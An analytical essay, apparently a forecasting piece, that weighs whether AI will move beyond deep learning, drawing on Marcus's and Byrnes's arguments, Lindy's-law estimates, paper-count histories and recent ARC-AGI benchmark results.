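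Marcus has argued since 2001 that neural networks work better together with exact symbolic tools, and these systems support him. Because he has called for the combination for so long, it is not a retreat from a bolder claim, as some critics describe it. But the systems still depend mainly on deep networks, so they bring the field no closer to leaving deep learning. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls neurosymbolic AI a "broad church" and includes AlphaFold, which uses a deep network to predict the shapes of proteins. A definition that broad excludes few leading systems. Marcus counts any network with useful code around it as neurosymbolic, much as some defenders of deep learning claim every successful rival as their own.

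He himself says that today's hybrids are only a starting point. He wants systems with explicit knowledge, more reliable reasoning and models of the world, and expects these to come "in time". William Regli, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, calls combining the two approaches "architecting this kind of two-headed beast". His colleague Brandon Colelough thinks the missing part is a "conductor" that decides when to use each. If a neural network filled that role, roughly as an LLM with tools does today, the system would still depend mainly on deep learning.

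### Byrnes and the cortex

Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a more abrupt break. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he writes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, by which he means figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. He doesn't think images and video, more RL or better surrounding software will change this, though he says he won't argue the point in that piece. As an example of what AI can't do, he describes writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human help. People do such things, so some algorithm must be able to do them.

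Byrnes thinks this algorithm is mostly in the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He believes it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to store what an adult knows. Evolution also had little time to change the brain after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet people later invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple way of learning that nobody has discovered, since neuroscientists have dozens of theories of the cortex and none has led to a program that can do what it does.

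Byrnes thinks LLMs lack the ability to figure things out without imitation. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means rather than starting to repeat it. Byrnes also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy, whereas an LLM that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it. Like Silver and Sutton, he thinks that learning from people's text, though it made LLMs capable quickly, inherently limits how capable they can become.

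He estimates that the new paradigm will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", which from June 2025 means 2030 to 2050, though he adds that nobody really knows. He defends the early end by noting that GPT-4 came only five years after LLMs first appeared, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. If his probability were spread evenly over the range, which he doesn't claim, a little under a third of it would fall before late 2036.

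Byrnes also expects training to take a thousand times less computation than developers used for LLMs in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations. One commenter on his post estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. At the same price, Byrnes's training run would cost around $13,000, and tens of thousands of groups could afford it. Another commenter objected that neuroscience is an old field and that, if LLMs stall, there is no good reason to expect a replacement within five or ten years. The first commenter replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments on the scale of a brain, and gave AGI by any route, brain-like or not, about a 20% chance within a decade if LLM progress fizzles.

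If Byrnes is right, such a system will displace LLMs and still use RL, but his argument leaves open whether it will use deep learning. He accepts that it would be machine learning, and objects only to calling it "just" another variety. He compares it to AlphaZero and thinks human competence comes from RL together with planning. The new part would be a better algorithm for building a model of the world. He avoids describing this algorithm in detail because he thinks the world isn't ready for it, so it could be a new kind of network trained by gradient descent or something that doesn't use gradients at all.

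### Would a new paradigm arrive suddenly?

Greenblatt argued in a comment replying to Byrnes that technologies usually appear first in a poor version. An early brain-like method might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain to reach the same level, so it would run on a large cluster well before anyone could train it on a gaming computer. Developers would also combine it with LLMs, or train it on huge amounts of human text, to make the immature method useful sooner. The new paradigm could then continue existing trends instead of breaking them. Greenblatt added that simple ideas can take a long time to get working. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but LLMs took many years of research to develop.

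Byrnes answered that weak versions would come first, but that hardly anybody would notice them because LLMs would do the same things better. Once the new method does something impressive that LLMs can't do, he expects it to need at most about 30 person-years of research, and no more than two years, to reach superintelligence. He doubts that developers could improve LLMs by borrowing parts of the brain's design. In his view, they already know about the brain's other useful methods, such as temporal difference learning, and lack only the cortex's own algorithm. He also thinks more imitation would do harm. If something in your brain made you repeat whatever you had heard in a similar situation, you would probably understand less.

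Greenblatt was not convinced. He said that people do learn from imitation, and that developers only need to find some way to use human data, even if the brain's algorithm doesn't use it directly. He and Byrnes also disagreed about AlphaZero, which Byrnes cites as a system that needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. Greenblatt estimated that this step takes 30 to 300 times as much computation, which is a lot if the first version already fills a data centre.

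Another commenter supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts, perhaps twenty, that were each useful when they appeared. Engineers who discovered a few of them would have something that worked a little, and would still have to find the rest. Someone replied that this depends on the order of discovery. If you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, the copy may not run until you add the last piece, even though engineers developed the original from cruder engines that did run.

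The reply shows that Byrnes's scenario is possible, but Greenblatt's still seems more likely. Byrnes's scenario requires the cortex's algorithm to be almost useless to LLM developers until it is nearly complete, and then to improve extremely fast. If he is right, though, the leading systems of 2034 could all be LLMs, with no sign of what would replace them two years later. In Greenblatt's scenario, several years of mixed systems should come first, and people would disagree about when the field had left deep learning.

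### The brain is a neural network too

A common reply to all three critics is that the brain is a neural network, so a network must be able to do whatever people do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that networks can't, even in principle, reason. People learn algebra and play chess with neurons, and as far as anyone knows the brain has no separate system for logic. They do use paper for long calculations, as an LLM uses Python. Marcus and Chollet may still be right that adding symbols is the quickest way to build a good reasoner, but the brain is evidence that it isn't the only way.

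It is much weaker evidence about gradient descent. A real neuron is far more complicated than the units in an artificial network, and it probably can't learn by backpropagation in its usual form. Suppose a unit sends its output to two others through weights of 2 and −1, and the errors that backpropagation has assigned to those two are 0.5 and 0.3. Leaving aside the slope of the unit's own function, its share of the blame is:

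2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.3 = 0.7

A computer can look up both weights, but a neuron has no obvious way to read the strengths of those two connections, which are stored elsewhere in the brain. The brain may approximate the same calculation by other means, or it may learn by a different principle.

One of Byrnes's critics in the comments argues that the cortex could be running an algorithm that AI researchers already know, in a form so strange that nobody recognizes it. He cites Beren Millidge, who he says knows far more neuroscience than he does, for the view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". He also notes that several designs, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match the transformer without substantially exceeding it, which suggests to him that most gains come from scale. But developers train all of those designs by gradient descent, so comparing them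 can't show what a different learning rule would achieve.

Even if researchers discovered that the cortex learns by a rule other than gradient descent, that wouldn't mean AI should use it. Evolution was limited to rules that cells could carry out, and computers don't have that limitation. The brain's ability to learn from little data suggests that its rule might be better than gradient descent, but the rule might instead be a workaround for hardware that can't run backpropagation. If it is a workaround, engineers who understood the cortex would copy its wiring and train it by gradient descent, which would be a change of architecture within deep learning.

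## How often dominant methods in AI have been replaced

Chollet, Marcus and Byrnes argue from what they think deep learning lacks. A forecaster can also take the outside view, as Gleave did in 2019, and ask how often AI has changed its main method, without judging the merits of any proposal. The field has changed its main method several times, which supports expecting another change. How strongly it supports this depends on which past changes one includes and on whether a new method has to replace the old one to count.

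### From artificial neurons to deep learning

Neural networks are older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neuron. In *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières compared the scientific influence of neural networks and symbolic AI over seven decades. Neural networks led at first, but symbolic programs, which reason with hand-written rules, gradually took over from the early 1960s. The expert systems of the 1980s were also symbolic, with many more rules.

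Statistical learning became prominent in the 1990s and 2000s. Two popular methods were the Bayesian network, which records how the probability of one thing depends on others, and the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two kinds of example by the widest margin. Deep learning overtook these methods after October 2012, when a network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the network had an error rate of 17%, compared with about 27% for the best rival programs.

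The winning method was not new. According to the same researcher, someone at the event asked LeCun whether these networks were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he said they were exactly the same. The newer networks were trained on far more data and ran on faster chips. The next dominant method could therefore be one that researchers already know but have neglected.

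Reinforcement learning (RL) also declined and recovered, though the evidence for this is mixed. RL programs had mastered backgammon, Go, poker and several video games, all simulated worlds with a clear score. Language models then proved useful for a much wider range of tasks. Silver and Sutton write that the field "largely discarded" learning from experience until reasoning models and AlphaProof brought it back, but their chart of this decline and recovery is only a sketch.

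In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted accepted papers at five leading AI conferences. The number of papers on reinforcement learning (RL) increased every year, from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. The conferences grew almost as fast, so RL's share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Researchers evidently kept working on RL while the most prominent systems relied mainly on text prediction.

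### The 2019 count of 16,625 papers

The best-known use of the outside view on this question is an MIT Technology Review article, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019). The magazine used the abstracts of every paper in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive, up to 18 November 2018. It counted how often individual words appeared per 1,000 words of text in each year. It also calculated the percentage of papers that mentioned each of several methods, such as neural networks and support vector machines.

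The counts showed three trends. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, words such as "logic", "rule" and "constraint" became rarer, while "data", "network" and "performance" became more common. Hao attributes this to the failure of projects that tried to write down common sense, which needed too many rules. Neural networks then pulled ahead of other kinds of machine learning from the early 2010s. Last came a rapid increase in mentions of RL, which Hao credits to AlphaGo's defeat of the world champion. (She dates that match to October 2015, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, according to TechRepublic.)

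Hao drew a bolder conclusion from this history, that every decade had "essentially seen the reign of a different technique": neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different. If so, deep learning's era might soon end.

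The paper counts don't support such a neat sequence. The archive's AI section began only in 1993, as Hao acknowledges, so it misses the field's first four decades. For the 1990s and 2000s, her own analysis found steady competition among several methods, with none clearly dominant. Cardon and colleagues date the return of neural networks to the mid-1990s, well before Hao does, but they compared neural networks only with symbolic AI. Their search terms included "expert system" and "perceptron" but left out Bayesian networks and support vector machines.

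Deep learning has remained in use since 2019 even though the most popular topic has changed. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" through 2022. The number reached 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, almost a fifth of all papers. The number of papers labelled "deep learning" grew steadily over the same period, and this count probably understates its use, since researchers writing about LLMs don't need to mention that LLMs are deep networks. *SciEvo* (2024), which ranks keywords across 2 million papers from many disciplines, also shows deep learning and RL becoming prominent from the 2010s and LLMs attracting attention in the 2020s.

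Domingos could still claim to be right about the 2020s if LLMs count as a new technique. Hao's sequence includes the move from Bayesian networks to support vector machines as a change of dominant technique, although both are statistical learning, so the move from image networks to LLMs might count too. If deep learning itself has to be replaced, his prediction has been wrong so far, with three years of the decade left.

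Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would become big. They looked for topics that were new, growing fast, present at three or more of the five conferences, and still fairly small. They set the thresholds using data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics as of 2022, and checked which topics had at least tripled by 2025. Of the 71 topics they flagged, 19 (27%) had at least tripled, compared with 13.5% of all 223.

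The ten strongest candidates from the 2025 data include reasoning, LLM agents, world models and state space models (recurrent designs such as Mamba). All ten are forms of deep learning, uses of it or ways of studying it. This is mild evidence that no rival is about to take over academic research. The evidence would be stronger if the method didn't flag only topics that first appeared in the previous three years, which means it would miss an old method that came back under its old name, as neural networks have done before.

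### Alexander's calculation

Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to put numbers on the outside view. On Astral Codex Ten, he dates the transformer and the LLM to 2017, nine years ago, and modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago. He expects an equally revolutionary advance to take about as long again, which means about sixteen years for one on the scale of deep learning.

His estimates follow from a simple formula. If a method is t years old, the chance that its successor arrives within the next s years is:

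P = s/(s + t)

The usual argument for this formula assumes that we are observing a method at a random moment in its period of dominance. LLMs have been dominant for nine years (t = 9), and we want the chance that they will be replaced within the next ten (s = 10). If they are, their dominance will last less than 19 years in total, so more than 9/19 of it has already passed. Since a random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, the chance that more than 9/19 has passed is 10/19, or 53%. The same calculation gives 38% for deep learning.

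The result changes a good deal with the starting date, and with the assumption that age matters at all.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of a successor within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs began in 2017 | 10/(10 + 9) | 53% |
| Deep learning began in 2010 | 10/(10 + 16) | 38% |
| Deep learning began with the ImageNet result of 2012 | 10/(10 + 14) | 42% |
| Deep learning began with backpropagation in 1986 | 10/(10 + 40) | 20% |
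| Shifts arrive at random, once a decade on average | 1 − e^(−10/10) | 63% |

There is a case for each of the starting dates. Other researchers took notice in 2012. LeCun's remark that the winning networks were the same as those of the 1980s supports a date near 1986. Starting with McCulloch and Pitts in 1943 would lower the chance of replacement within ten years to 11%, but the successor would then presumably have to do without artificial neurons. People choose these dates knowing what happened afterwards. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer as a new design for machine translation, and few readers could have known that its publication would later be considered a starting date.

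In the last row, the chance of a shift is the same every year, so the method's age makes no difference. The two assumptions can give quite different estimates. In 1996, for example, the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning the World Series. Their chance of winning by 2005 was 10% under the Lindy formula, and 26% if each of the 30 teams had an equal chance every year. They won in 2005, but that is only one data point.

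### When age predicts survival

The example comes from Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, a critique of the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had applied the formula to everything from Broadway plays to the human species. Caves accepts that, in a large group of things chosen without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. He denies that this licenses a prediction about a particular thing once its age is known. What matters then is how long such things usually last:

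P(lasts s more years) = Π(t + s)/Π(t)

Π(x) is the share of similar things that last at least x years. The Lindy formula holds only if Π(x) is proportional to 1/x. Lifetimes then have no typical length, and half as many things last 20 years as last 10, and half as many last 40 as last 20.

Dogs have a typical lifespan, so Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. He offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six dogs over ten years old that it would not live to twice its current age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying he didn't do bets and that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the list. All six dogs have since died, and Caves says he would have won every bet.

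Nobody knows whether AI methods have a typical lifespan. If Hao's sequence were right and each one lasted about a decade, deep learning would be overdue for replacement. Lindy's law implies instead that a method that has lasted sixteen years is less likely to be replaced soon than one that has lasted six, so a forecaster can't use both arguments to support the same estimate.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives a better argument for putting some weight on age. Even if the yearly risk of replacement never changes, age can predict survival as long as we are unsure what that risk is. Suppose we initially think AI is equally likely to replace its main method once every 10 years on average or once every 40. At the start, the chance of a replacement in the next ten years is 43%. If the method then survives 16 years, the slower rate becomes more than three times as likely as the faster one,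 and the chance for the following ten years falls to 32%. The chance falls because the method's survival is evidence that replacements are less frequent, not because the method has become harder to replace. Ord also notes that experiments have confirmed the Lindy effect for some kinds of thing and not for others.

Even the wording of the law affects the result. Alexander takes a method's age as the median of its remaining life. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien civilizations might last, takes the mean remaining life to be proportional to age. If deep learning's mean remaining life equals its age of 16 years, that version gives:

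1 − (16/26)² = 62%

The chance is much higher than 38% because a few extremely long-lived methods raise the mean far above the median. Most people who quote Lindy's law don't say whether they are referring to the mean or the median.

### How many changes there have been

A simpler approach is to count past changes and assume that they continue at the same average rate. Sources differ on how many there have been. Cardon and colleagues mainly distinguish machines that apply rules supplied by people from machines that find rules in data. By that division there have been two changes, towards symbolic AI in the 1960s and back towards learning in the 1990s. Jensen and colleagues list four paradigms since 1956 (symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems, statistical learning and deep networks), which makes three changes. Hao describes six periods, each dominated by one method, which makes five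 changes.

If these changes arrived at random over the 70 years since 1956, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is:

- 25% with two changes
- 35% with three
- 51% with five

A rate of one change per decade would require seven changes, more than any of the three lists contains. Looking at a single subfield can produce a much higher count. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of language processing, describes researchers alternating between exploring new methods and exploiting the best one, in cycles much shorter than the scientific revolutions described by the historian Thomas Kuhn. At that scale, the arrival of LLMs was a revolution, even though LLMs still use deep learning.

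Even with an agreed list of past changes, there are too few to estimate the rate precisely. For three events in 70 years, a standard 90% confidence interval for the underlying rate implies an 11% to 67% chance of at least one more within ten years. The interval is also valid only if the three events are of the same kind, which is doubtful. Expert systems extended symbolic AI with more knowledge, while deep learning replaced methods designed on quite different principles.

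Jensen and colleagues add that a dominant paradigm always looks permanent to the people working in it. Its early supporters publicize what it can do, most researchers are busy using it, and its successor is often obvious only in retrospect. This is a good reason to discount the confidence of people who work on deep learning, but it isn't evidence that deep learning will be replaced, because a lasting method would look permanent too.

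### More researchers and harder ideas

One objection to estimates based on history is that the easy discoveries have already been made, so the next one should take longer. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between major advances about constant. He expects a successor sooner than Lindy's law predicts, because AI has grown unusually fast and AI systems may soon do some of the research themselves.

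Alexander's reply fits poorly with his formula. If the interval between advances stays constant, a forecaster needs the average interval and can ignore the age of the latest method. He partly allows for this by treating his Lindy dates as an upper bound on the wait, but then they are no longer predictions of when the successor will come.

AI research has grown very fast. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. Over those nine years they accepted as many papers as they would have in 33 years at the 2017 rate. If each new paradigm took a fixed amount of research, equal to ten years of work at the 2017 rate, about three should have appeared in that time. Researchers produced LLMs, image-generating diffusion models and reasoning models, but all of these use deep learning.

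Papers are a crude measure of research, and ideas may have become harder to find, but a more likely explanation, at least in part, is that most of the additional researchers worked on the existing method. Khanbayov and Kurban find that research is concentrating on fewer dominant themes than in 2017–2020. If the field grew eightfold while the share of researchers looking for alternatives to deep learning fell from 20% to 5%, the number looking for alternatives would only double. Alexander's point about numbers is therefore a better reason to expect major advances of some kind than one that replaces deep learning.

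### Arrival and displacement

Another limitation of Alexander's figures is that they estimate when an advance as revolutionary as the LLM or deep learning will arrive, not whether it will displace existing methods. An important new method may not replace the old one. The transformer replaced recurrent networks in language processing and made deep learning more dominant. The 53% for an LLM-sized advance is therefore very little evidence of a departure from deep learning. The 38% for an advance as important as deep learning is more relevant, since deep learning did displace the methods that led before it, but such an advance could still be a new way of training deep networks.

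LLMs became the most common topic at the five conferences only during 2024, seven years after the transformer. If a successor to deep learning took five years to go from its first success to use in the leading systems, that first success would have to come by 2031 for the method to be dominant by 2036. The Lindy formula then gives 5/21, or 24%, down from 38%. With the shorter delay that Alexander expects, say two years, it gives 33%.

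If half of all advances on this scale displaced deep learning and the rest added to it, the chance of a departure by 2036 would be about 12% with the five-year delay and 17% with the two-year delay. If only one in five displaced it, the chances would be 5% and 7%. History is too short to establish the actual share. Caves advises against relying on numbers like these when better information is available, because forecasters usually learn more from watching how something develops than from knowing its age.

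## Whether the weaknesses named by critics have shrunk

Critics have said fairly precisely what deep learning does badly, so a forecaster who follows Caves's advice to watch how it develops knows what to look for. In 2019 Gleave told AI Impacts that the obstacles were memory, transfer between tasks, the step from simulation to real robots, and the number of examples networks need. He couldn't imagine one simple trick that would solve them all. The other two criticisms are Sutton's, that deep learning systems don't learn on the job, and Chollet's, that they handle unfamiliar problems badly.

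If a weakness has survived seven years of scaling, that is a reason to expect a move to another method. If it has shrunk, the forecast depends on whether the improvement came from scale, a new idea within deep learning or a hybrid system. Difficulty with novel problems is by far the best measured weakness, because Chollet has spent years building tests for it.

### What an ARC puzzle asks

Each of Chollet's original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows example pairs of input and output grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. For example, every input might contain several blue shapes, while the output keeps only the largest and turns it red. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the right output. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

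Chollet wanted a test that nobody could pass from memory. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help, and that each puzzle comes with too few examples to learn the rule by statistics alone. Official scores come from puzzles that developers can't see. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the originals.

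Developers of the tests often say that humans can solve 100% of them. For ARC-AGI-2, this means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But the average person scored only 60%, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports.

### What solved the puzzles

The program that won the first big ARC contest, in 2020, searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations rather than relying mainly on deep learning. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Similar programs led for three more years.

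Deep networks overtook them in 2024 with test-time training. The program typically takes the few examples in a puzzle, rotates and recolours them to make many more, and trains the network on these by gradient descent before it answers. The method scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. It shows that gradient descent can learn something from very few examples if the network has had the right preparation.

Reasoning models then did better still. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in March 2026, the latest language models did poorly on the original puzzles if they had only learned to predict text and couldn't reason before answering. Solving ARC therefore took a new idea within deep learning, applied to a large language model, rather than scaling up text prediction alone.

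Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose very quickly. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

Hybrid systems contributed to this progress. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles. Its software had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, ran the program and had the model fix its mistakes. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher without Poetiq's software, on puzzles that developers can't see.

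Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* tests how far a system can get without a neural network. Their system uses evolutionary search to look for short programs that explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the network that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The network had won with 24%, though perhaps on a different set of puzzles. This is decent evidence that search finds answers a small network misses, as Chollet would expect. But a language model on its own now scores about three times as high as the combined system.

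### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the keys do and how to win. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is roughly:

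score = (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly good human player needed on a first attempt, and a is the number the AI needed. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI gets 25% for the level. If the AI took 100, it gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. A model with a total of 0.50% may therefore have finished many early levels using far more actions than the human, rather than finishing one game in 200.

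Small changes in the scoring rules can greatly affect low scores. At the benchmark's launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6, measured against the second-best of ten human players. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* compares models with a player nearer the middle and reports 0.50% for the same model.

| Date (2026) | Model | Software around the model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
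|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own settings | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.00% |

The fair comparison over time is from 0.50% to 62.7%, since those models all played through ARC Prize's standard software. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests and admits that TNW had printed the comparison itself.

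ARC Prize's newest results are probably comparable to the 99.9% figure. They list GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above the standard figure, so they evidently include runs with a company's own settings. Gemini 4 Carbon is listed at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Models from three companies have now scored above 97% on a test on which no leading model reached 1% in March.

### How much of the problem was memory

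Astra's two scores differ mostly because of memory. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's settings also carry over the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and they replace the record with a summary when it gets too long, a process called compaction.

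OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier test of the same settings on an older model. In the official harness at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after each action and had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of moves passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

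OpenAI stood to benefit from that result, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra also support it. On games that Astra solved under both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's settings and took less than a third of the time. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under those settings, well above its best score under the standard setup.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the 99.9% score depended on proprietary software that OpenAI's rivals can't use. Chollet is more lenient. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can switch on, if the tester reports them. That seems right, because a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and a test that erases the model's reasoning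 after every move partly measures something other than learning. The 62.7% score is still better for comparing companies.

The memory problem Gleave described has therefore shrunk a great deal for tasks that last hours. Most of the improvement came from better models and ordinary software around them, without a new learning rule. The software isn't enough by itself, because the model has to select what is worth keeping. OpenClaw, an agent with memory and the ability to run code, scored only 5.2% on the public games in May, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

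Some researchers are trying to make the notes more reliable. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that rates its confidence in each note from 1, an untested guess, to 5, a rule it has confirmed repeatedly. This should stop an early wrong guess from misleading the agent for the rest of the game. But a job lasts years, and summaries of summaries lose detail. A game that takes a person about 20 minutes can't show whether a model would remember why a client refused a contract nine months earlier.

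### Does the skill transfer?

Hand-written help for one game transfers poorly to another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built after studying three of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. For this reason, ARC Prize keeps such systems off its official leaderboard.

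Astra's result is much better evidence of transfer. The games used for official scores are harder than the public ones and were designed to have little in common with them. The designers also check that each game is new. They consider two games too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions. A model that masters 55 such games has learned something more general than how to play a particular game.

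How much more general is hard to say. ARC Prize's results include models with similar scores on the puzzles and completely different scores on the games:

- Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3.

Different settings may explain part of this gap, and squaring makes it look larger. Still, doing well on the puzzles doesn't guarantee much skill at the games, even though both are meant to measure the ability to handle something new.

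A test that ARC Prize doesn't run also raises doubts. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. When a puzzle used common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote down the hidden rules before its first move. On a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar puzzles. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, so nobody outside the company can check.

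Transfer has therefore improved within a family of tasks, probably through broader training and reasoning together. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests a limit, arguing that reasoning models do well where training has covered the subject and a program can check the answers exactly, whereas people can reason about subjects they know little about. The paper predates Astra, but the results on the games don't contradict it, because a program can check whether a player has won.

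### Robots

Simulation appealed to robot researchers because a simulated arm can fail a million times without breaking anything. But real friction, lighting and soft materials never behave quite as they do in the simulator.

V-JEPA 2 avoided this problem by learning to control a robot arm from internet video and recordings of real arms. This new deep learning method made simulation unnecessary for moving cups and boxes, but it did not solve the problem with simulation itself.

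PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Results from a working factory are stronger evidence than a demonstration, but a robot that handles a part every ten seconds at that success rate would fail about once every four minutes. Sorting parts is also among the more predictable jobs in a factory, and the figure doesn't show how the robot would do on a different line. Robots have improved since Gleave spoke, but there is much less evidence of this than of progress on puzzles, and little of it concerns simulation.

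### How much data a network needs

Critics who say networks need too much data may mean the data needed to learn one new task or all the data a network has ever trained on. These two amounts have changed very differently.

The games allow a comparison between AI and people on new tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with the median player who completed each level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. Once a leading model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would have to explore far more than a person.

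Astra does this partly by writing its own shorthand. In one game it recorded the turn number, its coordinates, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing, in a single line that looks like code. The network both writes and reads the notation in these runs, so the system still depends on deep learning, though Marcus might see the notation as evidence in favor of symbols. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it wrote maze solvers and planners for particular games, which made that system a hybrid in the ordinary sense.

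Astra needed less experience of the game than people did, but that comparison leaves out thinking time and price. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. That is roughly nineteen times what ARC Prize paid its human players, who received about $18 for each game they finished.

It also leaves out everything Astra learned before the game started. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for 20 years would take in 365 million words. K2-Horizon's first stage of training used 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words if a token is three quarters of a word. That is about 30,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since people also learn from what they see and do, and K2-Horizon can recall far more facts than any person. But the gap is so large that even a generous correction for these differences would not close it.

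Better designs have narrowed the gap in data efficiency only a little. The hybrid attention of Merrill and colleagues roughly halved the training tokens needed for one test of knowledge, and closing a 30,000-fold gap would take about fifteen such halvings. Jiayuan Mao's neural-symbolic hybrid cut the data needed by a factor of ten, but only for questions about simple pictures.

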